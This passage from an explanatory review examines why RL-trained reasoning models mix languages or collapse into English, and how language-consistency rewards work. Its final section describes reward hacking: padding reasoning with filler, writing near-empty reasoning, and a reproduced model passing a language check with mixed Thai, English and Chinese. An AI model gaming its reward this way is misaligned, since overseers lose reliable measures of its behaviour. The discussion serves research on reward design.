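Park and colleagues attribute the gains in collapsed models to reasoning in English, where the model is stronger, rather than to better reasoning in the original language. As evidence, they tested the larger OLMo 2 model on the same problems in English and Chinese, before and after training on Chinese questions. The share of problems it could solve only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it could solve in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%.

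After training, 95.7% of the problems the model solved in Chinese were ones it could also solve in English. That figure adds little, because it was already about 94% before training. The stronger evidence is that the trained model used almost no Chinese in its reasoning, so its higher score on Chinese questions could hardly have come from reasoning better in written Chinese.

Attempts to prevent the collapse offer a more direct test. Park and colleagues tried three when training Llama on Ukrainian questions. The first added a language reward, equal to half the share of Ukrainian words, to the reward for a correct answer. The second instead added a fixed bonus of 0.5 if the output was at least half Ukrainian and more than ten words long. The third left the reward unchanged but discarded any output in which at least half the words were English and sampled another.

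| Training on Ukrainian questions | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Added bonus for mostly Ukrainian outputs | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Mostly English outputs discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

Discarding the English outputs was enough to prevent the collapse and keep the model mostly in Ukrainian, even though it received no reward for writing Ukrainian. This supports the idea that English spreads because training reinforces successful English attempts.

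All three methods left accuracy 7 to 9 points lower than rewarding only correct answers did. The model had started at 53.8%, and the version with the proportional language reward kept about half of the original gain. Reasoning in English seems to have helped for this model and language.

The result may not hold everywhere. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an experiment on another small model in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a language reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy. If a model can return to its original language and score just as well, it probably didn't need to switch, though switching may have been an easier way to succeed early in training.

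R1-Zero occasionally mixed two languages that its base model knew well, whereas the models in these experiments mostly abandoned a weaker language for English. The nearest comparison is the training of Llama and Qwen on Chinese questions, where more than 90% of the words stayed Chinese. The English that remained in such runs was usually headings, technical terms or abbreviations within reasoning in the question's language, which is closer to the mixing DeepSeek described. If English and Chinese worked almost equally well for R1-Zero, the formula implies only a weak push toward either. But R1-Zero trained for more than five times as many steps as Qwen did on Korean questions, so even a weak push had more time to add up.

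## Does mixing languages help the model reason?

Mixing languages helps a model reason if the model solves more problems when it can switch languages than when it is restricted to its best single language. Researchers rarely make exactly this comparison. Some require the model to reason only in the question's language, which may not be its strongest. Others let the model switch freely and compare its mixed answers with its unmixed ones, but these may differ in more than language.

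Li and colleagues make the most developed case that mixing languages helps a model reason. They conclude that mixing is "a strategic reasoning behavior" and not just a by-product of multilingual training. They base this on comparing models from different stages of training, blocking language switches, and steering a model towards the switches that seem to help.

### Where the mixing appears

Li and colleagues ran two families of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high-school and early undergraduate level, in English and in Chinese. Fewer than 1% of the English problems led to any mixing, except in DeepSeek's base model. The table shows the results for the Chinese problems.

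| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Tokens per switch | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, later release | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
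| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's four stages | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues identify reinforcement learning as the stage that triggers language mixing, because it is associated with more mixing, while conventional fine-tuning is associated with less. The evidence depends heavily on QwQ-32B-Preview. Its successor, QwQ-32B, switched languages only slightly more often per token than the Qwen base model, and its much longer answers could explain most of the increase in problems where it switched.

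R1-Zero should provide a cleaner test, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. But Li and colleagues set aside the figures for its base model, whose output drifted into irrelevant text, so R1-Zero has no usable baseline. It also mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek had trained to keep to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled, which produces unlikely words more often.

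The two models also seem to have mixed languages differently. On the affected problems, R1-Zero averaged about two switches and R1 about sixteen, yet R1-Zero wrote more of its text in languages other than Chinese. This would fit R1-Zero writing long passages in English and R1 inserting isolated words.

Li and colleagues also followed one 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training. The share of its responses to English problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At the start, mixed responses averaged a score of 0.44 and unmixed ones 0.28. Mixed responses still scored higher at the next three checkpoints, but at step 1,200 they averaged 0.56 and unmixed ones 0.61.

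Li and colleagues infer that GRPO reinforced mixing because mixed responses earned higher rewards. This would require mixed responses to earn higher rewards than unmixed responses to the same question. The published reward differences are all consistent with using a single average per checkpoint, so they could reflect which questions drew mixed responses, unless every response answered the same question. The percentages are also multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint's figures come from only 64 responses.

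### What the model switches for

In QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning, the most common switches were short phrases, such as the Chinese for "similar" in an English sentence about triangles. Li and colleagues attribute these switches to the other language having a phrase that is more precise or uses fewer tokens. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two each, and one of those can also mean "meaningless". The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", perhaps because it had learned them better in English.

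Switches that save a token could help, though saving one token among thousands is unlikely to change an answer. Other switches look like habit. The model wrote "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English in the middle of Chinese text, possibly copying examples from its fine-tuning. When it got stuck, it sometimes changed language entirely, but often still failed to solve the problem.

### Blocking the second language

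To test whether switching languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues used monolingual decoding on QwQ-32B-Preview. This method blocks tokens from the other language as the model writes but still allows mathematical notation. On the Chinese version of MATH500, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems, from 90.6% to about 85%. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 0.0017.

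The effect reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination. The model did better on these questions when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues think that most problems of this type in its training data were in Chinese, and that the model was stronger in that language but still kept switching to English. Even by their explanation, then, the model switches languages habitually, which helps on some problems and hurts on others.

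Li and colleagues acknowledge that the block itself may reduce performance, which could also explain the loss on MATH500. If the model is about to write "undefined" with a probability of 90%, and the best Chinese alternative has a probability of 2%, the block makes it write the alternative and continue from a sentence that it would almost never have produced. Reinforcement learning may make this worse, because the model has practised on its own mixed text. Its accuracy could therefore fall even if mixing had never helped it.

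Accuracy improved on Gaokao Cloze, so blocking doesn't always lower it overall, but blocking may still have done damage that the benefit of staying in Chinese outweighed. One direct check would be to block Chinese words that the model uses as often as it uses the English ones. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the 5.6-point gap would be weak evidence about the effect of language. Another check would be to fine-tune the model briefly on monolingual reasoning, so that such text became familiar, and then measure the gap again.

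### Mixing, or access to a better language?

A model that is stronger in English will do worse when it has to solve a problem in Chinese. That loss shows that English is useful to the model, but not that alternating between the languages helps. In Li and colleagues' own results, a single language did better than mixing on all three benchmarks. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 92.6% of MATH500 when the questions were in English and it hardly mixed, compared with 90.6% when the questions were in Chinese and it mixed freely. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it scored 53.3% with English questions and 36.7% with Chinese ones. On Gaokao Cloze, reasoning only in Chinese beat free mixing. The comparisons on MATH500 and AIME are imperfect because the language of the question changed along with the language of the reasoning, and the Chinese questions were translations.

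Wang and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek's R1 family, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on questions in 15 languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 subjects. Language, difficulty and subject all affected how much the models mixed languages. The researchers then blocked tokens by script to make the models reason in either Latin script or Han script, which is used for Chinese, and accuracy improved notably in both cases.

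If a model is restricted to Latin script on a Hindi question, for example, it in practice reasons in English or another European language. The improvement therefore comes from moving to a script in which the model reasons better. It isn't evidence that mixing helps, because the restriction leaves the model fewer scripts to combine. For questions in English, French or Chinese, freedom to mix brought almost no gain. However, French and English share a script, so a script restriction can't separate them, and the French result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining the two.

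Restricting the models to Latin or Han script raised their scores, so blocking part of a model's vocabulary does not always do serious damage. But the restriction pushed the models towards familiar text, so these results do not show how much blocking harms a model when the required text is unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. A language model passes each word through many layers of computation, and researchers can estimate which words the intermediate results favour. The mix of scripts in these results closely matched the mix in the written reasoning, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that visible mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. Some agreement is unavoidable, because the final layers have to produce the words that appear and the model reads its earlier words as it writes. A preference also need not be useful, and QwQ-32B-Preview's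 preference for English seems to have hurt its performance on Gaokao Cloze.

A fairer test would train separate models to reason in one language or in a mixture, so that each writes in the style it was trained on. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, did this for Korean questions. They had a larger model write worked solutions in English, in Korean, or mainly in English with Korean names, quotations and key terms left in place. For the mixed set, they kept only solutions in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each style.

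| Model and test | Mixed reasoning | English reasoning | Korean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Korean language and culture | 54.9 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| Kanana, Korean language and culture | 74.6 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 55.8 | 48.1 | 25.6 |
| Kanana, mathematics | 57.4 | 60.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemma, general exams | 53.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
| Kanana, general exams | 64.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 |

Mixed reasoning scored highest in five of the six comparisons. Son and colleagues evaluated each model only once, so the leads of 0.8 and 0.4 points on general exams mean little. The advantage in Korean language and culture is larger and appears in both models. It is also plausible because models that reasoned in English often mistranslated the question, and the errors built up as their reasoning drifted from the original wording. In mathematics, mixing helped Gemma but hurt Kanana.

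This evidence isn't affected by blocked words or a weak comparison language, because English-only reasoning was one of the alternatives. It supports the fairly specific benefit of keeping a question's exact terms while reasoning in a stronger language. But Son and colleagues designed the mixture themselves and taught it by imitation, so a mixture that appears during outcome-based reinforcement learning might not follow the same pattern. English questions about mathematics also contain little that could be mistranslated.

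### Hard questions can produce both mixing and errors

Li and colleagues cite a contrary finding from logical reasoning but discount it because it comes from a single set of puzzles. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Responses containing certain foreign words generally scored lower than those without them. Xie and colleagues concluded that language mixing harms reasoning and recommended penalising it.

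A difference of this kind can arise even when mixing has no effect. Suppose a model answers 100 easy puzzles and gets 90% right, and answers 100 hard ones and gets 40% right, whether or not it mixes languages. If it mixes in 10 of the easy answers and 50 of the hard ones, its mixed answers will be right 48% of the time and its unmixed answers 72% of the time, only because more of the mixed answers are to hard puzzles. Xie and colleagues trained on puzzles with three to seven characters, so difficulty varied a good deal.

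Other results in the same analysis suggest caution. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those with "reevaluate" scored lower. The hyphen itself is unlikely to have improved the reasoning. The unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the model handled it less well because it was rare in the pretraining data. Chinese words might also be a marker of unusual responses. They became more common in English responses as training went on, which would be surprising if mixing did serious harm. However, responses also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, which gave Chinese words more chances to appear.

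Problem difficulty can also make language mixing look more helpful than it is. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview gave longer answers to harder MATH500 problems, and that longer answers had slightly more language switches per token. They interpreted this as the model using mixing to help with harder problems. But the same pattern would appear if the model were just worse at keeping to one language when its reasoning was long or going badly.

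Lin and Jurgens analysed 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, controlling statistically for differences between models, languages and questions. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the reasoning was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the question's language. Among mixed responses, a more even balance of languages and more accurate word choice were associated with correct answers, while frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. Smooth, natural-sounding switching was slightly more common in wrong answers.

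The estimates therefore suggest that access to English and correct use of words matter more than switching itself. Not all of them are stable, because in an earlier sample of about 7,000 responses the density of switches had no significant link with accuracy. Adjusting for a question's average difficulty also can't show whether a particular attempt has run into trouble. If an attempt goes wrong and the model then starts changing language every few words, dense switching will be correlated with failure without having caused it.

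Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned the models. Training them to translate ordinary sentences into English made English more dominant in their reasoning and their word choice more accurate. It also raised accuracy by 2.26 percentage points in four languages with little training text. Fine-tuning on examples of mixed reasoning produced almost no significant change in how the models switched languages. A statistical analysis by Lin and Jurgens suggests that the gain from translation training came through better switching, but the models may also have just understood the questions better.

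This objection applies less to the experiments that block switches or train on different styles, because they compare performance on the same problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, lost 5.6 points on an unchanged set of questions, so difficulty cannot explain the drop.

### Can a model learn when to switch?

If some switches help and others hurt, a system that told them apart should beat both free mixing and a complete ban. Li and colleagues tried to build one. They took points in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning where it had changed language or nearly done so, and generated the rest of the solution both with and without the switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if both versions had the same outcome.

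On Gaokao Cloze, about 76% of the 2,670 labelled switch points were neutral, meaning the switch made no difference to whether the model got the answer right. About 14% were beneficial and 10% were harmful.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads the larger model's internal activity, to predict the label. During generation, the probe could block a switch it predicted would be harmful or force one it predicted would help. They trained and tested it on separate problems, using five random splits of the data. Compared with free mixing, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12).

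These gains are small. They average fewer than two additional correct answers per division on MATH500, out of about 100 test problems, and fewer than one on Gaokao Cloze, out of 24. A probe trained on one set also raised accuracy on the other, by 2.12 and 3.00 points, which is some evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of particular problems. On AIME 2024, the probe trained on MATH500 did not raise accuracy, while the one trained on Gaokao Cloze raised it by 3.33 points, or one problem.

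The objection about unfamiliar text applies less to the probe result than to the 5.6-point loss, because the probe altered only selected words in the model's output and left the rest of its output unconstrained. The result is also hard to explain by the model being stronger in one language. On Gaokao Cloze, where the model did better in Chinese, about two thirds of the probe's interventions favoured English.

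It is unclear whether the change of language itself mattered. Changing any word in the middle of a long solution can alter the steps that follow, and some of the altered solutions will reach the right answer by luck. Many chance results would then be labelled as benefits or harms. The probe might also have learned to recognise when a solution was going wrong, in which case any interruption could have helped. In one example, it replaced the Chinese for "elegant" with the English word. Li and colleagues suggest that this avoided sounding immodest, but that has no obvious connection to solving a trigonometric equation. Researchers could test whether language matters by training a second probe to swap words for synonyms in the same language and comparing the gains.

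### Using several languages during training

Reasoning in different languages might help a model learn, even if mixing them does little for a finished model. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose that a model explores different ways of solving a problem when it reasons in different languages. They found that before further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, often did better on translated school mathematics problems when it could choose its language than when it had to use English. Of the languages they required it to use, Chinese gave the best average score.

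Wu and colleagues' method, polyGRPO, changes how GRPO collects its group of outputs. For each question, the model writes five responses. The model chooses the language of one, and the prompt asks for the other four in languages picked at random from a list of ten. Rewards depend on whether the answer is correct and the format is proper. GRPO then compares the five responses as usual, so a good solution in German can receive a higher advantage than a poor one in Thai. For comparison, they trained the same models with plain GRPO on the same multilingual questions, but with responses only in English.

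On English questions from four tests, the Qwen model averaged 70.6% after polyGRPO and 66.8% after plain GRPO. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.6% and 46.9%, respectively. Across all the languages tested, polyGRPO's average gain over plain GRPO was 2.5 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Qwen's largest gain was on English commonsense questions, from 75.5% to 82.0%, although the training problems were all mathematical.

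Wu and colleagues also report a 6.7-point gain over the untrained Qwen model in English. That figure is less certain than the comparison with plain GRPO, which doesn't depend on the untrained model's score. They give two such scores for English on one of the tests, 81.2% and 89.2%, and with the higher one the gain would be 4.7 points.

These gains were over reasoning in English, so access to a stronger language doesn't obviously explain them. But the prompt asked for each response in one language, so the languages varied mostly between responses, not within them. By the third pass through the training data, the model was answering more than 99% of Thai and Bengali questions in English, though it still inserted some terms from the question's language. Park and colleagues had observed the same drift. Wu and colleagues describe the multilingual phase as scaffolding for later reasoning. In that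 view, the finished model's language is largely irrelevant.

The gains may have come from variety in the responses, whatever its source. At the start of training, polyGRPO's responses were less predictable than those of plain GRPO, and a more varied group gives the algorithm more alternatives to compare. Asking for five different solution methods in English might have worked as well. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but they did vary the languages, and the table shows the average accuracy on the translated school mathematics problems.

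| Responses used in training | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English only (plain GRPO) | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| Four in set languages, one in a language of the model's choice (polyGRPO) | 64.7% | 75.9% |
| All in set languages | 59.3% | 75.6% |
| All in a language of the model's choice | 64.9% | 70.4% |

Letting the model choose its language every time helped the smaller model but left the larger one worse off than English alone, which suggests that free mixing isn't reliably useful. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With four responses per question instead of five, polyGRPO scored 59.4% on the smaller model, below plain GRPO, and 73.5% on the larger one, barely above plain GRPO. On a still smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, three random lists of five languages led to scores of 47.6%, 44.0% and 15.6%, against 47.2% for plain GRPO. These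 results support only a modest gain with a particular recipe, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs.

They also tried a less restrictive way to keep the finished model in the question's language, which was to begin its response with a short phrase in that language, such as "D'accord" for French, instead of blocking words. The share of responses in the right language rose from 9.6% to 99.1%, and average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.3%. Most of the loss came from languages with little training text, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 55.7%. In six languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and French, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 83.7%.

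## How does a language-consistency reward work?

A language-consistency reward leaves the model free to choose any word but gives a higher score to reasoning in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as a share of words:

language reward = target-language words in the chain of thought / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added this number, which lies between 0 and 1, directly to the other rewards, for general requests as well as reasoning problems. A chain of thought entirely in the target language therefore earned as much as a correct answer. On an English question, a model that reasons entirely in Chinese and answers correctly gets a total of 1, the same as one that reasons entirely in English and answers incorrectly. These totals exclude the format reward, which is the same for every properly formatted output.

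When DeepSeek tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, language consistency stayed stable throughout training, but it gradually deteriorated without the reward. The behavior the reward encourages depends on how developers count the words and how GRPO turns the totals into advantages.

### Which words count

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no rule for dividing Chinese text into words, deciding which language a word belongs to, or handling numbers, symbols and program code. The invented example in the first section is 85% English if its Chinese phrases count as four words, but 76% if each of their seven characters counts as a word. It is also unclear how DeepSeek chose the target language for a request that involves two languages. If a user asks in English for an explanation of a Chinese poem, a model that quotes the poem while reasoning might lose part of the reward.

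Some of these choices would hardly affect training. GRPO compares only outputs for the same question, so a rule matters only if it changes some outputs' shares more than others. If symbols counted as words outside the target language, a solution written entirely in English with 10% symbols would score 0.9, and one with 20% would score 0.8. Training would then discourage mathematical notation, even though English speakers can read it. If symbols didn't count at all, the model could raise its score by replacing foreign words with notation, whether or not that made the reasoning clearer.

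### When some answers are right and others wrong

Take the group of four outputs from the section on why mixing spreads, and suppose that the two mixed outputs are 80% English.

| Output | Accuracy | Consistency | Total | Advantage | Advantage without the language reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mixed | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.39 | +0.58 |
| 2, mixed | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.39 | +0.58 |
| 3, English | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.91 | +0.58 |
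| 4, English | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.69 | −1.73 |

The mean total is 1.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.384. Output 3 now has the largest advantage, but the update still reinforces the two correct mixed outputs. It also still favours mixing overall, because the two English outputs have an average advantage of −0.39. The language reward has weakened the push towards mixing by about a third.

The earlier formula shows what a reversal would take. For a given question, the push was proportional to *a* − *b*, the success rate of mixed outputs minus that of the others. If mixing lowers the average consistency score by *d*, the push becomes proportional to

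(a − b) − d

In the example, mixing raises the success rate by 0.5 and lowers consistency by only 0.2. Training discourages mixing once the loss in consistency exceeds the gain in accuracy.

DeepSeek's reward should therefore be much better at preventing cross-lingual collapse than at removing scattered foreign words. A response that reasons wholly in another language loses a full point, and no gain in accuracy can exceed that. But a response with 4% foreign words, roughly the share Li and colleagues measured in QwQ-32B-Preview, loses 0.04 points. Mixing at that level would still spread if it raised the success rate by more than 4 percentage points.

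### When every answer is right, or every answer is wrong

The language reward has more influence when all outputs in the group are equally accurate. Suppose all four are correct, but two are 95% English and two are entirely English. The total rewards are 1.95, 1.95, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Without the language reward, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Here the training signal comes entirely from the 0.05 difference in language reward, and the advantage of −1 discourages the mixed outputs more strongly than the previous example reinforced them.

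When outputs are equally accurate, the size of the difference in their consistency scores doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.999, 0.999, 1 and 1 would lead to the same advantages as 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. If only one output in a group of sixteen had a stray foreign word, its advantage would be −3.87. A miscounted word would have the same effect as a real switch. If a program mistook "Cauchy" in a Chinese solution for an English word, the update would discourage everything in that solution, including good reasoning.

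The same happens when all four answers are wrong. The totals fall to 0.95, 0.95, 1 and 1, but the advantages are still −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes two wrong solutions more probable because they are in English. Groups like this occur on questions that are far too hard for the model, and groups of correct answers occur on questions it reliably answers correctly. In both cases, the rewards within a group differ only because of language. This may be why a reward that barely discourages light mixing in the first example can remove most of it over a long training run.

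DeepSeek later removed the division by the standard deviation, so in *DeepSeek-V3.2* the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. With the same rewards, the four correct outputs would have advantages of −0.025, −0.025, +0.025 and +0.025, and the group with one wrong answer would have +0.15, +0.15, +0.35 and −0.65. Small differences in language would then have a small effect on training, instead of counting as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

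### A small bonus for passing a language check

*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a yes-or-no version of the reward. In preliminary experiments without a language constraint, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They were coherent, but Mistral considered them undesirable for users.

Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It also used the system prompt to tell the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the problem. To calculate the reward, a program removes mathematical notation and blocks of code, then runs a fastText classifier separately on the problem, the thoughts and the answer. If the classifier assigns all three the same language, the output earns 0.1. Proper formatting earns another 0.1, and a correct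 answer earns 0.9. Mistral reports that these measures left little mixing, and that the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

This design enforces consistency less strictly than DeepSeek's in two ways. First, the classifier gives each text a single label. A chain of thought that is 80% English will probably be labeled English and get the full bonus, which leaves no incentive to replace the remaining 20%. Second, the bonus is small. Reasoning in another language lowers the reward by 0.1, while a correct answer adds 0.9, so training would still favor a complete switch if it raised the success rate by more than about 11 percentage points. In Park and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's accuracy before training was far more than 11 points higher in English than in Thai.

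A bonus of this size can still have a large effect. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, some in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with and without a bonus of 0.1 for responses in the target language. The table shows the share of reasoning lines in the target language on translated mathematics problems.

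| Training | French | Portuguese | Japanese | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.2% | 58.8% | 96.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Then reward for correct answers only | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Then the same with a language bonus | 90.4% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 89.7% | 96.9% |

The bonus prevented an almost total collapse in every language. It helped that the fine-tuned model already reasoned mostly in the target language, which gave the bonus plenty of such reasoning to reinforce. The bonus would do nothing for a model that never used the target language, because no output would earn it.

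Like DeepSeek, Mistral doesn't appear to require a correct answer for the bonus, so the bonus could also affect training on groups in which every answer is wrong. But Mistral subtracts only the group's mean and then rescales the advantages across a larger batch of outputs, so a group whose outputs differ only in language gives a weaker training signal than one whose outputs differ in accuracy.

### Making the language a condition

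Other researchers regard such bonuses as too weak. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, gave language priority over accuracy when they trained M-Thinker, a pair of models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. If a detection program finds any language other than the question's in either the reasoning or the answer, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

accuracy × (1 + alignment)

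where accuracy is 0 or 1 and alignment is a score between 0 and 1. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore scores below a wrong answer in the right one.

The alignment score is meant to transfer the model's skill in English to its weaker languages. Before each round of training, the model attempts the English version of every problem several times, and the researchers pick one of its correct solutions at random. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then compares the intermediate results in that solution with those in the model's new solution in another language, such as Korean, and scores the overlap. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own English solutions rather than a stronger model's because they expected its own to be closer to its ability in other languages.

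A penalty this strict works only if the model can already satisfy it. Before training, the smaller model stayed in the question's language in fewer than 1% of its responses to Japanese, Korean and Thai questions. Almost every output would have scored −1, so GRPO would have had almost no differences in score to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 correct solutions in the right languages. During reinforcement learning, they used only questions for which some, but not all, of the model's solutions were correct and in the right language.

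*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called LANG, which gives an output a reward of 1 if its language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. A correct solution that mixes languages therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong one.

The drawback is that successes can become very rare. Suppose a model reasons in Thai on 10% of its attempts at a Thai question, and 20% of those attempts reach the right answer. Only 2% of its outputs would earn a reward, and 72% of groups of sixteen would contain no success, so the model would learn nothing from them.

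LANG gives the model hints. At first, the prompt includes a complete solution in the question's language, written by a stronger model. The hint then shrinks along a cosine curve, to about 85% of the solution a quarter of the way through the schedule, half of it midway and nothing at the end. Languages are divided into three groups by how much training text they have, and a group's hints stop early once the model produces at least one successful output for enough of the group's questions. Fan and colleagues remove the hints because, in a pilot experiment, a model that always received them earned higher rewards during training but did worse when tested without them. It also repeated itself much more.

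These designs score the same outputs very differently. The table shows the results for the group with two correct mixed outputs, assuming that every language check detects the mixing and that the correct solution in the target language has an alignment score of 0.8. All the advantages use the standard GRPO formula, including those for Mistral's design.

| Reward | Correct, mixed (two outputs) | Correct, target language | Wrong, target language |
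|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| DeepSeek's word share | +0.39 | +0.91 | −1.69 |
| Mistral's bonus | +0.48 | +0.76 | −1.72 |
| M-Thinker | −0.83 | +1.62 | +0.04 |
| LANG | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The model still learns from correct mixed-language solutions under DeepSeek's and Mistral's rewards, but the stricter designs discourage them. M-Thinker's reward also slightly reinforces the wrong solution, because it scored higher than the two outputs that received −1. When all the answers are wrong, M-Thinker's reward still gives higher scores to those in the right language, as DeepSeek's does. LANG gives them all zero, so it never reinforces a failed solution for its language alone.

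*R3S* (2026) describes a compromise between these two designs. The reward is 1 for a correct solution in the target language and 0.1 for a wrong one, if the solution is properly formatted and free of excessive repetition. Anything in the wrong language gets 0. A wrong solution in the target language therefore scores only 0.1 higher than a correct one in mixed languages.

### Raising the standard gradually

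Wang, Liu and colleagues accept mixing as a temporary stage. They first translate 30% of the lines in English solutions into the target language and fine-tune the model on these mixed-language solutions. During reinforcement learning, a program identifies the language of each line, ignoring lines that contain only mathematics. The model receives a bonus of 0.1 if the share of lines in the target language reaches a threshold and the answer is correct.

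The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, the researchers check how many of the correct, properly formatted responses reach it. If at least 90% do, they raise the threshold by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. If the threshold stayed fixed, nearly every correct response would earn the bonus, and the model would have little reason to use more of the target language.

They also tried making the bonus proportional to the share of lines in the new language, much as DeepSeek's reward rises with the share of words. The model then switched languages faster, but its accuracy lagged behind throughout training. The researchers think it switched before it had learned to reason well in the new language.

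With this method, the KL penalty slowed the change of language that the researchers wanted, so they replaced the reference model with the current model whenever the two differed too much.

### Earning the reward without readable reasoning

All these rewards measure which language the reasoning is in, but none directly measures whether a reader can follow it. If the reward is the share of words in the target language, the simplest way for a model to exploit it is to add filler in that language. When the target is English, a chain of thought with 160 English words and 40 Chinese ones scores 0.8. Adding 800 words of English filler raises the score to 0.96, although the Chinese passage may still contain the decisive step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines its language reward with a length penalty, which should discourage padding.

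A model could also earn the consistency reward by writing almost nothing. "Let me work this out", followed at once by an answer, is a chain of thought entirely in English. A model that did this would usually lose the accuracy reward on problems that require written reasoning, but it would have no accuracy reward to lose on problems it never solves, and a short text offers fewer chances to switch language. Wu and colleagues, whose method deliberately varied the language of the reasoning, guarded against this kind of shortcut by withholding the format reward from reasoning shorter than 100 characters. LANG's reward gives no incentive to write empty reasoning when the answer is wrong, but any text in the right language earns the reward if the answer is correct.

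When Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker's training on their own fine-tuned model, the detection program rated one mixed-language response as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%. The question, written in Thai, asked for the probability that a randomly chosen odd number below 2010 has a reciprocal with a terminating decimal. The model reached the correct answer in a mixture of Thai, English and Chinese. One line consisted of the Thai for "condition", the Chinese for "must", the English "factors into" and some notation.

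The researchers argue that the two parts of the reward together caused this. The alignment score was higher for solutions that resembled the model's English reasoning, and a moderate amount of Thai was enough to pass the language check. In their experiments, the plain bonus of 0.1 with the same kind of check largely worked as intended, which supports this explanation. A weakness in a language check may therefore do little harm until another reward gives the model a reason to exploit it.

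Stricter measurement shows how widespread language mixing was. When a response counted as consistent if at least 80% of its lines were in the target language, 38.2% of the reproduced model's responses were both correct and consistent. Raising the threshold to 95% lowered that figure to 22.9%. For the model trained with the plain bonus, the same change lowered the figure only from 31.6% to 27.2%.

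Zhang and colleagues reported nearly 100% language consistency for the original M-Thinker, but they measured it with the same criterion they had used as the reward, so the figure can't rule out this kind of gaming. The reproduction doesn't prove that the original model also gamed the reward, because the reproduction started from a different model. Reading a sample of the original's responses, or measuring their consistency with another tool, would show whether it did.

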